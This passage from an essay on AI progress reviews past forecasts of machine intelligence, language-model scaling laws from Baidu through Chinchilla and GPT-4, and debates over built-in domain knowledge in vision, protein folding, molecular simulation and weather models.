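| Kurzweil, 2005: 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 | About 2023 | Short by a factor of about 100 |
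| Kurzweil, 2005: a machine passes a Turing test | 2029 | Met early, on Turing's terms |
| Legg, 2009: roughly human-level AI | 2025 to 2028 | Undecided |

Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast did well. In October 2022 Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090, a graphics card with a peak speed of about 83 trillion operations a second. It cost $1,599, which is under $1,000 in 1998 money, though that price doesn't include the computer the card needs. But Moravec had also estimated that the brain's memory was equivalent to 100 million megabytes, and the card has 24,000, about 1/4,000 of that.

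Kurzweil's hardware dates were too early. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a critical blog post, examines his 1999 prediction that a $4,000 device would perform 20,000 trillion calculations a second by 2019. The machine it uses for comparison cost over $10,000 and performed about 11 trillion a second, less than a thousandth of the predicted speed.

His date for the Turing test looks better. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time. GPT-4.5, instructed to play a character, passed as the human 73% of the time, so interrogators were right only 27% of the time, far below Turing's 70%. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, passed 56% of the time. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up about 6,500 times the storage Turing had guessed, though a smaller model might do as well. Kurzweil's bet on the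 test, with the entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, requires much longer conversations.

Legg's forecast has barely changed. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he now applies the 2028 date to an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and expects AI that covers the full range of human cognition three to six years later. Today's models are better than most people at mathematics and programming but less reliable at some ordinary tasks, so whether his earlier forecast has come true depends on how AGI is defined.

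Forecasts of the intermediate steps towards human-level robots were the least accurate. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec expected robots to develop abilities in the order that animals evolved them. Robots with the mental power of a lizard (5,000 MIPS) would do almost any simple household chore by 2010. Trainable mouse-like robots (100,000 MIPS) and monkey-like robots that rehearsed actions mentally (5 million MIPS) would follow, and human-level robots would arrive by 2040. Machines instead learned to write essays before they could reliably tidy a room. Computers passed the first two speeds long ago, but general household robots are still at an early stage.

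Another image in Moravec's 1998 paper fits later developments better. He imagined human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers did reach mathematics before hand-eye coordination, but they reached conversation sooner than his map implied.

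### Whether the reasoning was right

Moravec said it would count against his view if specific skills eluded robots even after they had enough computing power to match a whole brain. By that standard, power alone was not enough, because IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005 and nobody knew how to make it hold a conversation. In his 1998 commentary, the computer scientist Włodzisław Duch had called speed just one necessary condition. He cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, which emphasized how many logical inferences its machines would perform per second but achieved little.

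The method was also wrong to compare the speed of a brain with that of a cheap computer, because language models need most of their computing power for training. *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts the training of GPT-3 at about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly three times what a brain would perform in thirty years by Moravec's estimate. A $1,000 computer matching that estimate would have needed a century to train it. Ajeya Cotra's later "biological anchors" forecast refined the method by estimating training compute, and Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits it with predicting the current boom.

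Progress came when companies paid for very large machines, which Moravec had thought uneconomic. Yet he had also written that large computers "at the factory" could process the training data and that anyone could then copy the results into many cheaper machines, which could justify the expense.

Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his own estimate rose from 10¹² operations a second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the 1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. The last increase came from scaling up the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. Anders Sandberg, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, counted signals between groups of neurons and got 10¹⁶. AI Impacts, in *Brain performance in TEPS*, instead measures how fast signals travel between parts of the brain, and puts the brain within a factor of ten of the supercomputers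 of the time.

Because computing power grows exponentially, these disagreements have less effect on the forecast date, but a correct date is also less impressive. If computing per dollar improves by 49% a year, the recent rate for AI chips, a hundredfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by less than 12 years. Anyone who applied the method in the 1990s with a brain estimate between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ would therefore have forecast a year in the first half of this century.

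People also tend to remember only the successful forecasts. Moravec's 1998 forecast is famous, but in 1976 he had used much the same argument and been wrong by a factor of 10,000. Retellings also tend to make the successful forecast look more accurate than it was. Branwen wrote in 2020 that estimates like Moravec's had put affordable insect-level systems in the 2010s, and that they were holding up, but Moravec had placed insect-level systems in the 1990s and lizard-level ones in 2010.

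## The bet on larger language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4

Forecasts based on the brain's computing power gave a date for machine intelligence but no way to check progress before then. From 2017, researchers could check progress against smooth curves that showed neural networks' errors falling as the networks and their training data grew. OpenAI raised money and built its models expecting the curves to continue.

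### Straight lines at Baidu

Dario Amodei had noticed at Baidu that bigger speech recognizers worked better. After he left, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured the effect systematically in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained leading networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large samples of data, and searched for the best network size for each sample. This took about 50 years of GPU time. In all four fields, once there was enough data to do better than guessing, error fell as a power law in the amount of data.

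The slopes differed greatly between tasks. Ten times as much data halved the errors of image classifiers (an exponent of −0.31) but cut the loss of word-level language models by only 14% (an exponent of −0.066). At that rate, halving the loss takes almost 40,000 times as much text. Theorists had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, which would have meant that the same improvement needed far less data.

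Better designs lowered the line without making it steeper. Two different kinds of recurrent network had nearly the same exponent, and a better training algorithm reduced the loss of character-level models by about 5%. At those models' slope, achieving the same reduction with data alone would take about 70% more text. If this holds generally, a better design has the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed amount, and a rival with enough data can match it. But Hestness and colleagues tested only a few designs, so they could not rule out that another design would change the slope.

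In their speech experiments, when only the data grew, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million after about 860 hours. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) points out that they had no formula for the error of a network of a given size.

In May 2018, Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AI and Compute* on OpenAI's website. They estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase. Most of the growth therefore came from developers using more chips, running them for longer, and choosing chips better suited to the work. Over these six years, the willingness to spend mattered more than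 the falling price of computation, which Sutton's essay emphasizes.

### GPT-1 and GPT-2

These are the published sizes, training data and compute of OpenAI's GPT models. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (June 2018) | 117 million | About 7,000 books | About 1 |
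| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages | Not published |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia | 3,640 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Not published | Not published | Not published |

GPT-1 showed that pretraining on plain text gave a model a good start on other tasks. After OpenAI fine-tuned it on labelled examples of each task, it beat the best previous systems on 9 of 12 tests. GPT-2 could attempt many tasks with no fine-tuning. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that this suggested a single language model might serve for all of them.

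GPT-2 was not yet good at these tasks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, notes that GPT-2 answered only 4% of the questions in one test of factual knowledge. But it could translate a little French, even though OpenAI had filtered all but 10 megabytes of French text out of its training data. Larger versions of GPT-2 also had lower perplexity, which *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) gives as the reason OpenAI went on to train much larger models.

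### A company that could pay for compute

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that depended on donations. In March 2019 it set up OpenAI LP, a company controlled by the non-profit that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. OpenAI said at the time that it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and later provided the computers OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

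Branwen argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that OpenAI changed its corporate form because it believed in scale. With no patron like Google, it had to earn the money for larger models. In Branwen's view it also had little to lose, because it could never have beaten DeepMind using DeepMind's approach. OpenAI's announcement of the change supports the point about money, but the point about DeepMind is an outsider's guess.

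### The first scaling laws for language models

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied the formulas that the Baidu work had lacked. They trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and fitted three power laws:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

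Here N is the number of parameters (excluding vocabulary and position embeddings), D is the number of tokens, and C is the compute in petaflop/s-days, divided optimally between model and data. Each law applies when the other two quantities do not limit performance. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a similar-sized one with 48 narrow layers.

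The laws also indicated how to divide compute between model size and training text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. For each token, each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, plus about four more operations to work out how to adjust it. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger, use only about twice as much text, and stop training well before the model has finished improving.

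*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) remarks that this advice seems odd given the exponents, because loss falls faster with data than with parameters. The explanation is that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so a larger model partly substitutes for more text.

The scaling laws could not all hold forever. Because training text would grow so much more slowly than compute, the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. They speculated that by then a model might have extracted all the reliable information in text.

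### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

Brown and colleagues credit Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with first predicting that a giant language model would keep improving. GPT-3 tested this prediction with over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Its training compute, by the rule above, was 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP (6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens), or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

For the tests, OpenAI put a few examples of each task into GPT-3's prompt, the text that the model continues, instead of fine-tuning the model. If a prompt lists "cheese: fromage" and "bread: pain" and ends with "apple:", the most likely continuation is "pomme". The model's parameters do not change, so the examples have no effect on later prompts. This is called in-context learning, and nobody had designed a mechanism for it.

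To find out how it depends on size, Brown and colleagues trained eight models on the same number of tokens. Four of them scored as follows:

| Parameters | Guessing a passage's last word, no examples | Same task, with examples | Trivia questions, with examples | People's accuracy at telling its news articles from real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42.7% | 22.0% | 7.0% | 76% |
| 1.3 billion | 63.6% | 57.0% | 32.1% | 62% |
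| 13 billion | 72.5% | 81.3% | 57.5% | 55% |
| 175 billion | 76.2% | 86.4% | 71.2% | 52% |

With examples in the prompt, the two smaller models got worse at guessing the last word and the two larger ones got better. Those prompts also used a fill-in-the-blank format, so the examples were not the only difference. In the last column, people did barely better than chance against the full GPT-3.

Arithmetic improved more abruptly. The 13-billion-parameter model got about half of two-digit additions right, while GPT-3 got all of them right and 80% of three-digit ones. Memorization probably doesn't explain this, because Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions from the test and found only 17, and GPT-3's mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1.

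It is less clear that GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt, since the examples may only have shown it which familiar task to do. The best evidence for learning comes from an artificial task that ordinary text rarely contains, removing stray punctuation from inside words. GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with many. But the ability to translate must come from pretraining, and Brown and colleagues could not say where most tasks lie between these two cases.

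GPT-3 also did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it could almost never restore a word whose letters had been reversed. A bug had left some test material in the training text, and retraining would have cost too much, but a check suggested that this inflated few scores. Although OpenAI had bet heavily on scale, Brown and colleagues expected pure prediction to run into limits eventually, and suggested adding images, reinforcement learning and objectives learned from people.

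### Reading GPT-3's curve

The losses of the GPT-3 models fit the curve

L = 2.57 · C^(−0.048)

with C in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3 itself, C is 3,640 and the loss is 1.73. With a thousand times as much compute it would be about 1.24, or 28% lower.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* uses these figures and says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss from about 3.3, but this seems to mix two units. The 3.3 is in bits, since it is the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10. GPT-3's 1.73 is almost certainly in nats (units based on the natural logarithm, each about 1.44 bits), because Kaplan and colleagues worked in nats and their law gives 1.76 for the same compute.

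| | Loss in nats | Loss in bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 3.3 | 10 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| A thousand times GPT-3's compute | 1.24 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The loss fell by about 25% in either unit, though the perplexity almost halved. This comparison is rough because OpenAI measured the two models on different text. Branwen asked what a further 30% reduction might bring if a 50% reduction had brought so much. The correction helps Branwen's argument, because it means the next thousandfold increase in compute would reduce the loss by slightly more than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did.

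### A cool reception and slow rivals

OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020 without a blog post. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reports that the general reaction was disappointment, because a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 had improved only moderately on standard tests. Opinion changed over the following months as people tried the model, and by the end of the year the paper had won a best-paper award at a leading conference.

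Competitors seemed slow to respond. Five months after GPT-3's release, Branwen could find no newer model larger than Microsoft's earlier Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters, excluding models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Cost was not an obvious obstacle for the richest laboratories. Branwen cites an estimate of about $5 million for training GPT-3, and OpenAI had estimated that DeepMind used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days on AlphaGo Zero in 2017, about half the compute GPT-3 needed.

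Branwen's explanation was that the rivals lacked conviction, and that DeepMind held only the weak scaling hypothesis. DeepMind's Agent57, also from 2020, combined many techniques to beat a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari collection. DeepMind was willing to scale up a design that had already solved a hard problem, as it did with AlphaZero, but was less inclined to scale up a simple design to see what it would learn.

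But outsiders could see only what companies published. DeepMind's documentation dates Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter language model, to December 2020, a year before the company announced it, so the real delay may have been about seven months. By early 2022, AI21 Labs had announced a model with 178 billion parameters, and Microsoft and Nvidia had announced one with 530 billion.

### Chinchilla corrects the recipe

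These models were much larger than GPT-2 but, like GPT-3, had all trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this was a poor use of compute. They trained over 400 models and used three methods to estimate the best balance between parameters and tokens. In one, they trained models of many sizes with the same amount of compute to see which had the lowest loss. All three methods implied that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times the compute, a developer should use about ten times as many of each, whereas the earlier scaling laws implied about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens.

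Their third method fitted this formula to the losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which comes from the randomness of text. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite training data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

To test the result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. The formula gives these losses, in nats:

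| | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from model size | Loss from limited text | Total, including E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Gopher was already so large that adding parameters would hardly have helped, but it had been trained on too little text. Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of tasks and scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Chinchilla also needed much less compute to run.

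Hoffmann and colleagues gave two reasons why the earlier laws had gone wrong. First, Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length. Developers gradually shrink the adjustments to a model's parameters during training, and the loss drops as they shrink. Measurements taken partway through a run, before the adjustments had fully shrunk, therefore made training on less text look worse than it was. Second, many of the models were very small, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced both results and found that the schedule was not essential. They traced the discrepancy to compute that the earlier work had not counted, an overly long warm-up at the start of training, and settings that did not suit every model size.

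Researchers at Epoch AI found that Chinchilla's published constants were inaccurate, but their own fit still supported its main finding, that model size and training data should grow in roughly equal proportion. Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found that about the same ratio was close to optimal on a different collection of text. GPT-3 trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. By the 20-token rule, OpenAI should have spent the same compute on a model with about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The rule minimizes only the cost of training, so developers who expect many users often train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run.

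Chinchilla was a setback for the recipe but not for the belief in scale, since it got better results from the same compute. The power-law relationship between loss and compute also held up. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed the literature and found that nearly all studies report an exponent of about 0.05 when they fit a simple power law to compute. But a simple power law sets no floor above zero on loss, so it cannot hold indefinitely. Extrapolated to a thousand times the compute, GPT-3's curve gives a loss of 1.24, well below the 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated for a perfect predictor. The two figures are based on different text and tokens, so they do not strictly conflict, but the comparison is a reason to distrust long extrapolations. There is also no accepted theory to support them, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling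 Law?* (2025) still described the reason for the power law as unclear.

### GPT-4, predicted in part

In 2022, Branwen expected large companies to keep their best models from the public for fear of bad publicity. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT that November contradicted this forecast, which *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* now calls its most important wrong prediction. Google responded to the launch by merging its Brain team with DeepMind and concentrating on a competing model, Gemini.

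OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's size, data or compute, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI has estimated the compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 70 times GPT-3's. The report describes how OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on a sample of the company's own code that was not in the training data. The researchers fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and it was very accurate. A company could now estimate a model's final loss roughly before spending tens of millions of dollars on a single training run.

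OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on one ability, writing short Python functions, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate. Early gains are easier to see in the logarithm than in the success rate itself, where they would barely show. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The method requires the small models to succeed at least occasionally, so it cannot forecast an ability they lack entirely.

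Other abilities remained hard to predict. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model judges whether a bet was wise in cases where a good bet lost or a bad one won. Before GPT-4, larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, so extrapolation would have predicted another decline, but GPT-4 did very well.

GPT-4's exam results were impressive but uneven. It scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored 213. OpenAI put these scores at about the 90th and 10th percentiles. Eric Martínez later argued that the comparison group included many people retaking the exam, and that GPT-4 would rank below the 69th percentile among typical July candidates. On an advanced high-school exam in English literature, GPT-4 got the same low grade as GPT-3.5.

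GPT-4 did about as well on multiple-choice exam questions before OpenAI trained it on human feedback as it did afterwards, so most of this ability came from pretraining. This is consistent with the scaling hypothesis, but OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, data or design, so outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement over earlier models came from scale.

Frontier training runs in 2026 probably use well over a thousand times as much compute as GPT-3's did. Developers now rarely publish the figure, but Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025.

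## Where built-in structure and domain knowledge proved decisive

Progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 supported the view of people who trusted general methods. Other fields are a harder test of the bitter lesson, because researchers there still build domain knowledge into their systems and have often compared versions with and without it.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, published the best-known reply to Sutton, *A Better Lesson*, a week after Sutton's essay. He argued that machine learning still depends on human ingenuity, but in different places. He pointed out that people still design each network, choose how to train it and label its examples, and he called it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out.

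One of Brooks's examples was a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can recognize red in almost any light. Brooks thought tens of millions of training images were too few to teach this skill. He thought collecting enough images and labels would build in knowledge just as much as programming the skill directly would.

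Some of the ingenuity Brooks describes can be reused, which weakens his objection. A rule about stop signs helps only with stop signs, but the Transformer, which Google researchers designed for translation, now processes text, images and molecules. Labels are harder to reuse. Brooks also expected learning to become impractical as progress in chips slowed, citing a doubling time of up to twenty years for the computation on a single chip. AI chips have improved much faster than that, though partly through specialized designs, which he counted as another form of human effort.

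Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, published a different reply in April 2019. He accepted that enough data can replace human assumptions, but thought that people have to fill the gaps when data is insufficient. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) quotes his line that "the trouble starts when we need to extrapolate", meaning to predict cases outside the range of the data. Floris den Hengst had made a related point within days of Sutton's essay, that the supply of useful data for some tasks may have natural limits.

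Astronomy shows why extrapolation is hard. Keivan (2026) contrasts Kepler's third law, from 1619, with Bode's law, from 1772, a simple formula for the planets' distances from the Sun. Bode's law fitted the known planets and correctly predicted Uranus and the dwarf planet Ceres, but it fails for Neptune, which it places at 38.8 times the Earth's distance from the Sun instead of 30.1. Kepler's law, which has a physical basis, correctly gives Neptune's year as about 165 Earth years. Welling's point therefore favours correct knowledge of how a system works, but a neat rule that someone believes in may be no better than a curve fitted to data.

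### Images

Brooks's first example of useful built-in knowledge was convolution, which assumes that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. He predicted that making a network learn this would increase the computation needed by "many orders of magnitude".

Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested a less structured design in 2020. Their Vision Transformer cuts a picture into squares, typically 16 pixels wide, and treats them like the words of a sentence. It processes every square the same way, so it keeps a little of convolution's assumption, but it has to learn which squares are next to each other. The table compares the best Vision Transformer with a large convolutional network that Google had trained on the same collections. The scores are their accuracy on ImageNet after both were fine-tuned on it.

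| Images in pretraining | Vision Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9% | 81.3% |
| 14 million | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| 303 million | 88.6% | 87.5% |

The Vision Transformer overtook the convolutional network somewhere above 14 million training images. On the largest collection, it also needed only about a quarter of the computing time, so Brooks's prediction about computing time was wrong for this design.

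Nottingham, in *the bitter lesson six years on*, takes the result as proof that scale can replace built-in assumptions. That seems right, but later work complicates the story. Within months, Facebook researchers got a Vision Transformer to 81.8% accuracy using only the 1.3 million images, mainly by training it on many distorted and blended copies of them. This put human knowledge about pictures back in through the data. Then in 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at DeepMind pretrained convolutional networks on about four billion images and found that they matched Vision Transformers with similar compute, which suggests that convolution does not limit accuracy, at least up to that scale.

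### Proteins

Both sides of the debate often cite AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids. It learned from examples, but its designers also built in a lot of biology and geometry. Its main input is an alignment, a table of related proteins from many species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. One part of the network updates its estimates for pairs of amino acids in groups of three, because the distances must be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can be at most 10 apart. A final part builds the structure in a way that does not depend on the protein's orientation.

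In the 2020 protein structure prediction competition, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best group. Its training took about 11 days on 128 TPU cores, far less computation than GPT-3 required, so its lead did not come from enormous computing power. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi estimates in his essay *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that academic researchers would have needed at least five or six years to match it.

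DeepMind also retrained the program with parts removed. Removing the component that handles rotation had little effect by itself, but accuracy fell substantially when the team also stopped the network from refining its answer over several passes. Accuracy dropped sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences, so evolutionary data seem to have mattered more than the elaborate treatment of rotation.

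AlphaFold 3, from 2024, kept the alignments and the groups of three but gave the alignments a much smaller role. It replaced the built-in handling of rotation with an ordinary network that starts from a random cloud of atoms and removes the noise step by step. The network learns about rotation from randomly rotated training examples. This design made it easier to cover DNA, RNA and drug molecules, which do not share a protein's regular backbone. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed 76% of drug-like molecules correctly, against 52% for a leading physics-based program that was given the protein's true structure.

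Too much else changed between the two versions to credit the improvement to the removal of geometry. In *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, chaitjo suggests two reasons why the removal did so little harm. The noisy intermediate clouds are not real molecules, so physical rules help less with them. Transformers also run so efficiently on current chips that they get many more training steps for the same money, which is an example of Hooker's hardware lottery.

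This had drawbacks, however. In the drug-molecule test, 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions had the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one. The program also predicted orderly structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. DeepMind reduced the second problem by adding predictions from an earlier AlphaFold to the training data, which is the kind of move Brooks had described.

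Removing the alignments has been harder. In 2022 Meta's ESMFold replaced them with a language model trained on millions of protein sequences. ESMFold was much faster than AlphaFold 2 but scored lower on recently solved structures, 0.83 against 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Exact symmetries

Physics offers the cleanest test, because some of its symmetries are exact. If someone turns a molecule by 90 degrees, the forces on its atoms turn by 90 degrees too. A network f is equivariant if it obeys this rule by design:

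f(g·x) = g·f(x)

where x is the input and g is any rotation. An ordinary network has to learn the rule, usually from rotated copies of its training examples.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared a standard Transformer with an equivariant one. Both predicted how three to ten solid objects would move as they fell and collided, with 400,000 simulated scenes available for training. When data were scarce, the equivariant network was far better, but the standard network matched it if trained for thousands of passes on rotated copies of the scenes. With plentiful data and equal compute, the equivariant network's loss was about half the standard network's at every budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

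At its rate of improvement, the standard network would need about 13 times as much compute to match the equivariant one. The fitted curves converge slightly and, if extended, would meet at around 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred million times the largest budget in the study. But the difference in slope is within the margin of error, so they may never meet. In practice the advantage is smaller than 13-fold, because the equivariant network ran less efficiently on its chips, and networks with the same FLOP count could differ tenfold in training time. Brehmer and colleagues also built some physics into the "standard" network. They forced both networks to move each object as a rigid whole, which improved the results substantially.

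A study of atomic simulation found a stronger effect. Chemists can calculate the forces between atoms from quantum mechanics, but the calculation is slow, so they train neural networks to approximate it. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples and fitted a power law in compute to each.

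| Treatment of rotation | Exponent | Fall in error with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing built in | 0.14 | 28% |
| Simple arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.17 | 33% |
| Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.26 | 44% |
| Detailed directional patterns that turn with the molecule | 0.40 | 60% |

These results conflict with what Hestness and colleagues found at Baidu, where better designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. If the slopes hold, the gap between the structured and unstructured networks widens with scale, contrary to the bitter lesson. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried teaching the symmetry to the unstructured network by penalizing violations, but training took six times as much compute and the slope did not change.

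Their models were small enough to train on a single GPU, though, and the unstructured network may have been a weak baseline. Ordinary Transformers were unstable in their experiments, so they used a design that passes messages between neighbouring atoms. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, did get an unmodified Transformer to work, with up to a billion parameters. It was competitive with a physics-based network on some measures of energy and force when both had the same data and training compute.

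The model had also learned some known physics in training. In its early layers, the attention from one atom to another fell roughly with the square of the distance between them, as electrical forces do. Most of the attention was within 6 to 12 ångströms, about the range that designers of physics-based networks choose by hand. In later layers, the range grew for isolated atoms and shrank for crowded ones, whereas a fixed range is the same for every atom.

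*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein et al., 2026) calls the choice between built-in and learned symmetry an ongoing debate. It notes that the efficiency advantage of equivariant networks, which have symmetry built in, often disappears in comparisons that account for their extra parameters. Still, some of the leading models in 2026 are strongly symmetric. *EquiformerV3* (Liao, Hoffman et al., 2026) reports the best results on three major benchmarks with an equivariant network, and the main models it overtook were also equivariant. The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* claims that mathematically principled designs bring only marginal gains while scale brings new capabilities, which is a fair description of language models but not yet of atomic simulation.

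### Weather

For decades, forecasters have divided the atmosphere into boxes and solved the equations of motion and heat for each. Few fields have more reliable domain knowledge. DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) uses none of these equations. It was trained on 39 years of past weather and predicts the next snapshot of the world's weather from two earlier ones, six hours apart. It was more accurate than the leading physics-based model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90% of 1,380 measures. Its successor GenCast (2024), which produces a range of possible forecasts, beat ECMWF's equivalent system on 97% of 1,320 measures. In February 2025 ECMWF began running its own learned model alongside the physics-based one, and reported improvements of up to 20%. Google's WeatherNext 2 (November 2025) was better than its predecessor on 99.9% of variables and forecast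 times.

Learned weather models such as GraphCast replace the physical equations in the forecasting step but still depend on them for data. GraphCast was trained on reconstructions of past weather, which ECMWF made by combining observations with its physics-based model. The same kind of model also helps prepare the snapshot of the weather from which each forecast starts.

Google's NeuralGCM (2024) is a hybrid model that solves the equations for large-scale air flow and uses neural networks for clouds and other processes too small for its grid. Its forecasts of up to 15 days were competitive with those of both learned and physics-based systems, and it could also simulate decades of climate. But its developers found that it did not extrapolate to climates very different from today's.

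The best support for Welling's warning comes from rare events. In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind. ECMWF's physics-based model beat GraphCast and other leading learned models at nearly all forecast ranges, and the learned models' errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record. In a more controlled experiment, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones from a learned model's training data, and the model then failed to forecast the strongest storms. When they removed such storms from only one ocean basin, the model could apply what it had learned from the other basins there. Forecasting weather that is new to one region may therefore require only interpolation from a model trained on data from the whole world, and the main difficulty is weather that no region has yet recorded.

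### Tables of ordinary data

Most business and medical data come as tables, with a row for each customer or patient and a column for each fact. The standard method for making predictions from these tables is a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to single columns, such as whether income is above £30,000, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Trees are also a general learning method, so comparing them with neural networks is more a comparison of two inductive biases than of knowledge and computation.

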